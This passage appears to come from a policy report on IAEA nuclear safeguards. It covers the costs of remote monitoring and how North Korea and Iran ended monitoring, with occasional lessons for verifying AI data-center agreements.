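With the number of inspections as the outcome and all the variables included, neither links nor integrated safeguards had a clear effect. In a narrower version without the workload factors, more data streams were again associated with slightly more inspections, and each state under integrated safeguards was associated with about ten fewer.

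These estimates are too large to be the actual effects of remote transmission. At 2.5 days per stream, 1,790 streams would add nearly 4,500 person-days a year, about 30 percent of the 14,777 days the IAEA spent in the field in 2024. Sending images to Vienna seems unlikely to create that much work at the plants.

The figure for integrated safeguards has the same problem. If the IAEA had saved 176 days in each of the 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022, it would have saved about 12,100 days, most of its current total. Xerri and Nackaerts estimated in 2004 that the saving would be around 5 percent of all person-days. Cooley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that ending quarterly inspections at light-water reactors had saved several hundred days. By 2011 integrated safeguards also covered the Holy See, Monaco and Palau, where the IAEA never had 176 days of inspection to cut. It is credible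 that integrated safeguards reduce inspection days, but not that they save 176 days per state.

The likely cause is the data, which had only 43 yearly figures for eight variables, most of which rose together. Remote transmission was not in routine use for the first 18 of those years. In some years the IAEA counted facilities or states instead of streams, and single missing years were filled with the average of the years on either side. With so little independent variation, a regression can easily assign the effect of one rising series to another.

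Growing workloads probably explain much of the correlation between data streams and inspection days. Suppose 1,000 plants each need ten days of inspection a year. Later they move more spent fuel and would each need 13 days without remote monitoring. Meanwhile, the IAEA installs 500 streams, each of which saves two days. Total effort rises from 10,000 days to 12,000, so each stream appears to add four days. The regression controls for the number of plants, but this doesn't correct for the heavier workload because the number of plants hasn't changed.

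Similarly, in Iran after 2016, the nuclear deal brought new online monitors and much more work for inspectors. The model excludes such special cases.

A fixed budget could have the same effect. If the IAEA can pay for a set number of inspectors and remote links free some of their time, managers will send them to other plants. Total person-days then stay the same, even though the links save work at every plant that has one, because the total depends on the budget rather than on how many inspectors the IAEA needs.

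Person-days also leave out the work of technicians and headquarters analysts. This omission cannot explain the result, because it should make remote links look better than they are. If an analyst in Vienna spends two days reviewing pictures that an inspector used to review at the plant, the person-day count falls by two but the amount of work is the same. Some of the cost has also moved to computers. By 2022, information technology had replaced safeguards equipment as the department's largest expense after staff, according to the IAEA.

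A saving of 277 days would be hard to see in the yearly totals. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 3,011 field verifications for that year, up 6 percent from 2,843 the year before. A change of 2 or 3 percent would be hard to distinguish from year-to-year variation of that size. The regression is therefore weak evidence that links increase inspections, and it does not support the view that they reduce the total.

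### When a link pays for itself

The IAEA does not publish the price of a typical link, so this example combines a few published averages with illustrative figures. The equipment that the IAEA's safeguards department had in service in mid-2025 cost an average of about €4,700 per item. If a link needs ten such items, the equipment costs €47,000, and €13,000 for installation brings the total to €60,000. The equipment in this example lasts ten years.

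| Cost of the link | Euros a year |
|---|---|
| Equipment and installation, spread over ten years | 6,000 |
| One maintenance trip | 4,200 |
| Data connection, €200 a month | 2,400 |
| Nine days of review in Vienna, at €600 a day | 5,400 |
| **Total** | **18,000** |

A visit by one inspector takes four working days, including two of travel. At €600 a day for salary, €1,200 for the flight and €900 for three nights' hotel and meals, it costs €4,500. The break-even point is:

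visits avoided per year = 18,000 ÷ 4,500 = 4

If inspectors visit a plant every quarter and the link replaces three of the four visits, the IAEA saves €13,500 a year, which is €4,500 less than the link costs. At a store of highly enriched uranium with monthly checks, a link that replaced eight of the 12 visits would save €36,000, twice its cost. If inspectors travel in pairs, the break-even point falls to two visits a year. The break-even point is higher for plants near the IAEA's regional offices in Canada and Japan, where travel is cheaper.

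Whether the link saves money depends heavily on the assumed cost of a visit. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2004* (2005) lists 2,302 inspections and safeguards costs of $120 million, including voluntary contributions. That is about $52,000, or roughly €40,000, per inspection. At that price, the link covers its cost if it replaces one visit every two years.

But this average includes laboratories, satellite images and managers' salaries, which the IAEA pays for whether or not an inspector makes a particular trip. The lower price is the right one for deciding on a single link. The average would matter only if links became common enough for the IAEA to employ fewer inspectors and support staff, which has not happened.

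At the lower price for an inspection day, the average link in 2010 saved less in travel than it cost. Facilities with links saved an average of less than three inspection days each, worth about €6,000, or a third of the yearly cost in the example. All 277 days saved would have been worth about €620,000, or 0.5 percent of the €125 million that the IAEA spent on safeguards that year.

A link that costs more than it saves can still help the IAEA's regular budget, which pays for inspections. Voluntary contributions, about €18 million of the 2010 total, can pay for equipment but not for inspections. If a government donates the link, the IAEA can spend the savings on inspectors elsewhere.

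### Quarantine and the price of a visit

The Covid-19 pandemic made sending inspectors much slower and more expensive. In 2021 inspectors spent 2,136 extra calendar days in the field in quarantine, equal to more than 14 percent of that year's person-days in the field and nearly eight times the number of days the remote data links had saved in 2010. Some inspectors had to drive across Europe, and the IAEA chartered private flights to reach some sites.

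If the visit in the example required 14 days of quarantine, it would cost €17,100 instead of €4,500, and the link would pay for itself by replacing roughly one visit a year instead of four. The plants that already had links could benefit immediately. At the others, technicians would have had to go through the same quarantine to install links.

Remote data links helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge while travel was difficult, but inspectors still had to go to the plants to count and measure material.

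The pandemic and the war in Ukraine have given the IAEA another reason to expand remote data transmission. In its 2026 plan, the agency lists resilience as well as efficiency as a reason for the expansion. A comparison based on normal travel costs leaves out resilience, which matters most when travel is disrupted.

### What earlier warning is worth

A link also shortens how long a broken instrument goes unnoticed. Suppose the IAEA has 1,000 systems that each fail once in 150 months on average, the target it used in 2014. About 80 will fail each year. If inspectors visit every 90 days, a failure goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, and a technician needs another ten days to get there. Together, the systems would be out of action for about 4,400 days a year. With links that report a failure within a day, the total falls to about 880.

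Each of those days could leave a gap in continuity of knowledge, which may force an inspector to measure the material again. Estimates of visits saved leave out that extra work because the IAEA never had to plan it. The links also let the IAEA check remotely that its connected equipment is still in place, which inspectors otherwise do by hand.

Remote transmission can give earlier warning of a diversion. If a reviewer in Vienna looks at a store's data every week, the longest delay is about seven days. The IAEA would need 52 visits a year to match that, instead of 12 monthly visits. At €4,500 each, the extra 40 would cost €180,000 a year, ten times the yearly cost of the link.

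Sending camera data remotely is by far cheaper than sending inspectors to check every week whether anything has moved, although only an inspector can open a container. Frequent checks matter even more for AI, because a company could finish an undeclared training run in the weeks between two visits to a data center.

Remote transmission gives early warning only if someone reviews the data promptly. If a reviewer opens hourly pictures only every three months, they give no earlier warning than a quarterly visit. Even when an alarm is real, the IAEA has to ask the host state for access to the site, and that state may have caused the alarm.

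## North Korea, where monitoring was removed twice

North Korea both caused the alarms at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and decided whether inspectors could stay. The site has a 5-megawatt (electric) graphite reactor, a plant that makes its fuel, and a reprocessing plant that North Korea calls the Radiochemical Laboratory. In December 2002, North Korean staff cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras. In April 2009, the government had the inspectors remove the monitoring equipment.

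### The mismatch in the 1992 samples

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material, and inspections began that month. North Korea said it had reprocessed spent fuel only once, in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium from that work and the liquid waste. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should show the same mix. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), contradictions began to emerge in July. The plutonium matched neither the fuel's declared history nor the waste. The IAEA suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

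The IAEA asked to take samples at two sites in Yongbyon that it believed were connected with nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly seen the above-ground part of one, a building under military control, and later learned that it also had an underground floor. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. On 12 March 1993, it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, about nine months after the first contradictions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

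Seals and cameras could not have caught this breach, because the reprocessing took place before the IAEA arrived. Over the following year, North Korea restricted inspections. Cameras at the reprocessing plant stopped for certain periods between February 1993 and March 1994, and inspectors found broken seals. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes how they took new samples and mapped gamma radiation to find out what had happened in the meantime. The first results showed no sign that the plant had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel.

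### The reactor fuel that nobody set aside

Measuring the fuel in the reactor could have settled much of the argument. North Korea said this fuel was the reactor's first load, but if it was not, an earlier load might have supplied undeclared plutonium. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to select and secure certain rods during the next refuelling so that it could measure them later.

North Korea announced on 19 April 1994 that it would refuel soon, and on 12 May that it had already started. The IAEA sent inspectors and offered three ways to preserve the evidence. The UN Security Council urged North Korea to keep the measurements possible. North Korea kept unloading fuel, and in early June the IAEA reported that the opportunity to make them had been lost.

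### Eight years of frozen plants

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze the three plants at Yongbyon and two larger graphite reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts, that it was still building. The deal also provided for two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons.

At the Security Council's request, the IAEA began monitoring the freeze in November. The IAEA says it kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously, sealed material and equipment, and ran 15 cameras around the clock. In 1996, the work required three or four inspectors while staff packed spent fuel rods into cans.

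An IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996) says that North Korea refused to allow monitors on the waste tanks, sampling at places the IAEA chose in the reprocessing plant, or measurements of the total plutonium in the spent fuel. Resident inspectors made short-notice visits where North Korea had not yet accepted instruments.

The IAEA could confirm that the plants were not operating, but not how much plutonium North Korea already had. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), an audit for the US Congress, warned that North Korea might have secretly removed waste from the tanks to hide earlier diversions, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 July 1998* (1998). North Korea had also refused to say where components for the two unfinished reactors were.

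### December 2002

On 16 October 2002 the US government announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program. The IAEA asked North Korea about it the next day but received no explanation. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) describes what followed.

- On 12 December North Korea wrote that it was lifting the freeze and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei replied the same day, asking it to leave them in place.
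- On 21 December staff cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled the cameras. Inspectors at the site informed Vienna that day.
- On 22 December staff did the same at the pond, which held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods.
- By 24 December they had also cut seals at the fuel plant and disabled the equipment at the reprocessing plant.
- On 27 December North Korea told the IAEA to withdraw its inspectors.

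Even without cameras, the IAEA could report that North Korea had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, because two inspectors were still in the country (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor*, 2002). The inspectors left on 31 December and took the cut seals with them. The Board received a written report dated 30 December and met on 6 January. On 10 January, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

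North Korea later said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June 2003 and was using the plutonium for weapons. It announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

### The return in 2007 and the second removal

In February 2007 six countries, including North Korea and the United States, agreed that North Korea would shut down and seal Yongbyon. Inspectors returned in July and confirmed the shutdown. The new arrangement was narrower than ordinary safeguards because it did not include accounts of nuclear material or checks on them. According to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2009), it also depended on voluntary contributions promised or paid by the European Union, Japan and the United States.

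The inspectors found that North Korea had installed new equipment in the reprocessing plant while they were away, including some for turning plutonium oxide into metal. They saw no reprocessing from then until April 2009. They also documented the steps North Korea took to disable the plants. In June 2008 it demolished the reactor's cooling tower.

On 22 September 2008 ElBaradei told the Board that North Korea had asked that morning for seals and cameras to be removed from the reprocessing plant. North Korea said it wanted to run tests without nuclear material, World Nuclear News reported. Inspectors finished the removal two days later, and by then North Korea was planning to bring nuclear material into the plant within a week, according to the IAEA (2008). North Korea barred inspectors from all the plants on 9 October and let them back in on 13 October.

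The final break came on 14 April 2009, when North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA after the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. The Board learned of the decision the same day. Inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras on 15 April and left the next day. On 25 April North Korea announced that it was reprocessing again, and a month later it tested another nuclear device.

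### What the equipment detected and what it missed

Seals, cameras and resident inspectors were good at showing whether the listed plants were operating. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) states that the reprocessing plant processed no spent fuel during the freeze. When the freeze ended, the IAEA knew the same day, well within its three-month timeliness goal for plutonium in spent fuel. But North Korea had announced its plans nine days earlier, so the equipment mainly confirmed them. North Korea may have announced them partly because it could not have restarted the plants unseen.

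Monitoring the frozen plants could not reveal the enrichment program. The best physical evidence of related work during those years came from Libya, which in 2003 told the IAEA about cylinders of uranium hexafluoride it had bought through a smuggling network. The IAEA concluded that the natural uranium in the largest cylinder, delivered in February 2001, very probably came from North Korea. If so, North Korea could already make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and had not declared this.

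In November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges inside the fuel plant, which the IAEA had monitored until April 2009. North Korea said construction had begun that month, right after the inspectors left. Monitoring had probably kept this building from being used for enrichment, but North Korea is unlikely to have developed the technology from nothing in 19 months.

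The visitors estimated the hall's capacity at 8,000 separative work units a year. North Korean officials said the machines were producing low-enriched uranium, but if rearranged, they could produce about one and a half significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year. An AI agreement that put meters only in listed data centers would have the same gap if a state could build an unlisted one.

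### Warning without an effective response

The table compares the time from North Korea's first notice to the IAEA until the damage was done. The reprocessing dates come from North Korean announcements, which the IAEA could not check on site.

| Event | First notice | Damage done | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor unloaded | 19 April 1994 | Chance to secure fuel rods lost, early June 1994 | About six weeks |
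| Freeze ended | 12 December 2002 | 8,000 rods reprocessed, end of June 2003 | About six and a half months |
| Second monitoring ended | 14 April 2009 | Reprocessing finished, end of August 2009 | About four and a half months |

The first bomb's worth of plutonium would have been ready before the reprocessing ended, so the useful warning time was shorter. Still, governments had months in 2003 and did not stop the reprocessing. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February, and the six governments held their first round of talks in August, after North Korea said it had finished reprocessing.

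The IAEA had little influence over any of this. In 1994 North Korea allowed some previously blocked inspection work because its negotiations with the United States were going better. In 1995, when those negotiations were stuck, it saw little point in technical talks with the agency. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, writes that the IAEA's mandate under any future agreement can be only as wide as the parties allow.

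### Was the freeze a success?

Defenders of the freeze argue that it stopped plutonium production for eight years. If the small reactor had made 5 kg of plutonium a year, an illustrative figure, it would have produced 40 kg in that time, or five significant quantities. The two unfinished reactors were designed for 50 times its electrical capacity together, so at the same rate per unit of capacity they would have made 250 kg a year, about 31 significant quantities. North Korea had not resumed work on them by 2011, and one of the 2010 visitors saw cranes dismantling the 50-megawatt plant.

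In a 1998 hearing, *Senate Hearing 105-842*, a U.S. senator complained that North Korea was still selling nuclear and missile technology to countries such as Iraq and Libya during the freeze. David Albright, who headed a research institute on nuclear proliferation, warned that year that North Korea might already have nuclear weapons made with plutonium it had from before the freeze. The freeze also left the spent fuel in the country, so North Korea could reprocess the fuel as soon as it expelled the inspectors.

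The deal's defenders have the better case on plutonium. The seals could not prevent a restart, but they let the United States check that North Korea was keeping the deal without having to trust it, and the deal gave North Korea a reason to leave the plants idle. The critics are right that the deal neither disarmed North Korea nor covered enrichment. Fixing that would have required access to undeclared sites, which North Korea had refused since 1992, rather than more cameras at Yongbyon.

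### What the IAEA can observe in 2026

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that North Korea had been extending an enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September and had completed the exterior by late October. Zwirko (2026) pointed out in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* that the news service NK Pro had reported the work in September.

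Satellite images can show a new building, but not how many centrifuges are inside or how far they enrich the uranium. Reactor activity is easier to see from above. In April 2026 Grossi reported a rapid increase in operations at the old reactor and more activity at the reprocessing plant and a newer light-water reactor. He estimated that the North had a few dozen warheads, according to Euronews (2026).

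Fuel movements are harder to follow. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimated that the light-water reactor could produce up to about 20 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, or two and a half significant quantities. The reactor's latest shutdown had lasted long enough that staff might have unloaded spent fuel or might still do so. Unloaded fuel would sit in a pond for several months before reprocessing, and an IAEA camera over that pond could show whether it had arrived.

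## Iran, where recordings were withheld and equipment removed

In February 2021, Iran at first let the IAEA's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings. North Korea, by contrast, had ended monitoring by cutting seals and sending inspectors home.

The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA far more access in Iran than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether, including the additional protocol. The ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in force, so inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly, but they could no longer get daily access on request.

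### Recordings under seal

Two days before the cutoff, the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organization agreed on a temporary arrangement for the equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/INF/2022/14, 2022) gives the terms. The cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant would keep recording. The IAEA would service them every three months, and the data would stay in Iran under seal. The arrangement was meant to let the IAEA reconstruct events if Iran returned to the deal.

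The seals made it hard to alter the recordings unnoticed, but the IAEA could not view them, so the arrangement gave no timely warning. If a camera had filmed workers carrying off centrifuge parts in March 2021, the agency would not have known at the time. An inspectorate would be in the same position if a data center operator kept its logs under the inspectorate's seal, to be opened only after a political settlement.

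The IAEA also needed Iran's permission to service the equipment. In September 2021 Grossi told the Board that Iran's failure to respond to requests for access was seriously compromising continuity of knowledge, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organization. Western governments dropped a planned Board resolution rebuking Iran after it agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Iran avoided the rebuke just by letting the cameras keep recording, without giving the IAEA any footage.

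The recordings were also incomplete. In June 2021, an incident that Iran called sabotage damaged IAEA equipment at Karaj, a workshop that made centrifuge parts. When Iran later showed inspectors the remains, the storage unit from one destroyed camera was missing. Iran did not allow replacement cameras until December, and the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had stood idle in the meantime. The Institute for Science and International Security says the monitoring gap lasted until January 2022 and doubts that the IAEA can determine whether Iran diverted components during it.

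### The removal of 27 cameras

On 8 June 2022 the Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran for failing to explain uranium particles at sites it had not declared. Thirty members voted for it, and only Russia and China voted against, according to The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*. The same day, Iran wrote to the IAEA that the cameras and instruments installed under the nuclear deal would be removed.

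Inspectors took down all 27 cameras, the online monitor and the flow meter between 9 and 11 June. They left the equipment and its recordings at the sites, under IAEA seals. The removal did not include around 40 other cameras covered by the ordinary safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

Grossi gave governments three to four weeks to reverse the decision. After that, he said, the gap would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to revive the deal, the Arms Control Association reported. They reached no settlement in that time. In September, in GOV/2022/39, the IAEA listed what it would need to restore its knowledge: all of Iran's production records, extra access, and proof that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's stock of centrifuges. Two months later, in GOV/2022/62,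 it added that the uncertainty would grow the longer the situation lasted.

### Why a gap in the centrifuge count persists

By September 2025 the IAEA had given up on part of the record. In GOV/2025/50, the IAEA said it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge for four things:

- centrifuges;
- rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges and the flexible joints between their sections;
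- heavy water, which some reactors need to make plutonium from natural uranium;
- uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for conversion and enrichment.

If inspectors lose track of a known stock of uranium, they can measure what is there and compare it with the last verified amount. With centrifuges, the IAEA wants to know how many the workshops have ever made, because any that are missing may be running in a secret plant. Inspectors cannot work out that total by counting the machines in the declared plants.

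To illustrate how the uncertainty grows, suppose the IAEA knows that a country has 10,000 rotor tubes when it loses sight of the workshops, which can make up to 200 a month.

| Months without observation | Fewest tubes possible | Most tubes possible | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 12,400 | 2,400 |
| 36 | 10,000 | 17,200 | 7,200 |

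The uncertainty is the number of unobserved months multiplied by the highest possible monthly output. If that output is 200 tubes and cameras return after 12 months, they can count every new tube, but the uncertainty remains 2,400 tubes. If the government then declares that it made 1,500 tubes during the gap and shows them all to inspectors, up to 900 more could still exist, enough for five cascades of the size Iran uses for its advanced machines.

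Records could narrow the range. If they showed that the workshops had bought carbon fiber for only 1,600 tubes, the number of tubes that could be hidden would fall from 900 to 100. But the inspected country supplies those records, and the IAEA had already said it could not confirm to what extent Iran was making tubes from carbon fiber that had never been under its surveillance.

A few hundred hidden centrifuges would matter because Iran has been enriching uranium to 60 percent since April 2021. By the standard formula, producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from that material takes about 60 separative work units if the tails contain 20 percent uranium-235. That is about 1 percent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

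The sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 could fill part of the gap, if they still exist. The IAEA left some of them at the Tehran Research Center and at two workshops in Isfahan. In June 2025, bombs hit a building at the Tehran center and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops to check whether the recordings there survived. Storing the only copy of evidence on the inspected party's premises exposes it to the same dangers as the plant.

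### How inspectors found the change at Fordow

Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The deal had limited enrichment to Natanz, but Iran began enriching at Fordow again in November 2019. By late 2022 the plant had two cascades of 166 advanced IR-6 centrifuges, one with modified pipework that made it easier to change how the machines were connected. Iran had declared three ways it might run the plant, and inspectors checked which one it was using. In November 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would also use the two advanced cascades to make uranium enriched to 60 percent.

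On 21 January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced and found that Iran had connected the two cascades in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. The next day they took dust samples from surfaces, and analysis found particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran attributed these to unintended fluctuations in enrichment.

Inspectors found the altered cascade connections at Fordow by looking at the pipes. The online enrichment monitor had been at Natanz, and Iran had already had it removed. A monitor on the right pipe at Fordow might have detected gas enriched above 60 percent, but it could not have shown which cascades were connected.

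Iran's explanation had some precedent. Samples from April 2021 had shown uranium enriched to as much as 63 percent when Iran was declaring 60 percent, and the IAEA had accepted that the level fluctuated. The jump to 83.7 percent was much larger. In May 2023 the IAEA said that the information Iran provided was not inconsistent with its explanation, and that it had no further questions at that stage. The 83.7 percent finding led the agency to inspect Fordow more often.

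### A partial return in 2023

In March 2023 Grossi visited Tehran, and Iran agreed to allow some additional monitoring voluntarily. In May the IAEA reinstalled cameras in centrifuge workshops in Isfahan and installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and at the pilot plant in Natanz. Iran still withheld the camera recordings, and the rest of the equipment was not reinstalled. In September 2025 the IAEA still gave February 2021 as the last time it had verified centrifuge manufacturing.

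Monitoring Iran remained expensive even with this reduced access. In September 2025, 122 inspectors had clearance to work there. The additional protocol and the deal's verification work had a budget of €10.4 million a year, up from €9.8 million in 2022, not counting ordinary safeguards inspections. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of that budget. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, puts the effort before the 2025 strikes at more than 1,000 person-days a year, including work on data.

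### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the IAEA arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the inspectors never went. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later.

The strikes hit seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, including all three operating enrichment plants, where the IAEA had counted more than 20,000 centrifuges. Inspectors stopped work on the first day and had left the country by the end of June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

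The IAEA then lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium as well as the centrifuges. It estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which it had verified all but 8 kg. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rauf writes that it would fit in as few as 16 cylinders about a meter long. On the first day of the strikes, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer.

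The two losses differ in how far the IAEA can repair them.

| What the IAEA monitored | Last verified | Prospects for restoring the record |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | The IAEA says it cannot restore it |
| Machines installed at the three enrichment plants | 27 May to 11 June 2025 | Inspectors would have to count what is left |
| Enriched uranium | May and June 2025 | Needs a report from Iran and new measurements |

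Recovering the uranium record would be slow, because bombing may have scattered some of the material among concrete and steel, and inspectors would face unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. The IAEA does have an accurate list of tagged cylinders from just before the attacks, but no comparable record exists for the rotor tubes Iran has made since 2021.

### The Cairo agreement

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran promised to report on the bombed plants and their material, but with no deadline. At undamaged plants, the IAEA would give notice and inspect as before.

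Within two days the IAEA announced visits to 11 undamaged facilities. Iran at first opened only one, the Tehran research reactor, according to the IAEA (GOV/2025/65). Late that month France, Germany and Britain brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

Some inspections continued. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2026/8, 2026) shows that by 27 February 2026 inspectors had been to every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. Iran had not given them access to any of the bombed ones. The total number of inspections therefore made progress look greater than it was, because inspectors had not visited the places where the highly enriched uranium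 had been.

The IAEA had to rely on satellite images for those places. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the 60 percent stock had likely survived the strikes.

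### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the day after the IAEA's report, and the inspectors stopped work again. In the first days, Grossi told the Board that the agency was concentrating on possible radiological emergencies (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026, GOV/2026/33) describes damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor.

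Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June. Later that month, after a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said that inspections in Iran would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By November they had not resumed at the bombed sites. Bushehr was the only place inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

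In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first strikes. The agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By then the IAEA had gone 17 months without checking Iran's highly enriched uranium, which it should verify every month.

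### Iran's reasons and the replies

Iran's legal case is strongest on the equipment removed in 2022. Its atomic energy organization argued that complaints about the lost monitoring had no legal basis because the measures belonged to the nuclear deal, the state news agency IRNA reported in *AEOI spox* (2022). The IAEA itself called the deal's measures voluntary. The organization's spokesman said the old system could return once the other parties kept their commitments, which included lifting US sanctions, the news site SpaceWar reported.

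In 2021 Iran also stopped following a rule that this argument does not cover, which requires it to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA says the rule is part of the safeguards agreement's binding arrangements and that Iran cannot suspend it on its own. If Iran had kept following the rule, the IAEA might have known where the Isfahan plant was long before June 2025.

Iran has also accused the IAEA of bias. In 2022 it called Grossi's report on the undeclared sites "hasty and unbalanced" and said the report relied on fabricated Israeli information. In 2026, after the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, Iran asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody disclosed or misused what inspectors learned, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A state that expects more air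 strikes has an obvious reason to hide the location of its remaining nuclear material, and a government that hosts an AI company could have the same fear about revealing the location of AI chips.

Iran's main argument is now that the attacks are to blame for the state of inspections. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, made this case in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025). A year later he said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also points out that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime.

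Grossi has said nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances or make cooperation depend on an end to threats. The agreement requires Iran to submit a special report without delay after an unusual incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation". In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical reason prevented inspections.

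The strikes explain why inspections stopped in June 2025, but they are a weaker explanation for why Iran has kept the bombed sites closed. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr a few weeks after that site came under attack in the spring of 2026. Russia, a partner Iran needs, supplies the reactor's fuel, and Rauf writes that the 2025 inspections there took place at Russian insistence. The sites Iran has kept closed are the ones where inspections might reveal what remains of its enrichment program.

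## What the cases have in common, and which features carry over to AI data centers

Governments ended the monitoring in North Korea and Iran. Elsewhere, when equipment failed, the causes were mostly ordinary, such as radiation, power cuts and late software. The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | Declaration | What the instruments recorded | What they missed | How they failed | Who could switch them off |
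|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Contents of a closed container | Whether anyone had opened it | What went in or out while it was open | Aging and accidents looked like tampering | Anyone with wire cutters, though not secretly |
| Cameras | Movements in a room | Still pictures | Contents of a cask | Neutrons corrupted the first digital cameras | The operator, by cutting power until the batteries ran out |
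| Fuel counters at CANDU reactors | Number of spent bundles | Radiation peaks and direction of travel | Rods removed from a bundle | Older software had trouble counting at some plants | The operator, by cutting power or cables |
| Enrichment monitors | Enrichment level | Gamma rays and pressure at one pipe | Gas that never passed that pipe | Deposits on the pipe distorted readings | The host state |
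| Mailbox declarations | Each item, before any inspection | Dated entries that staff could not change | False items that left before inspectors came | The plant packed many items too early | The operator, by making no entries |
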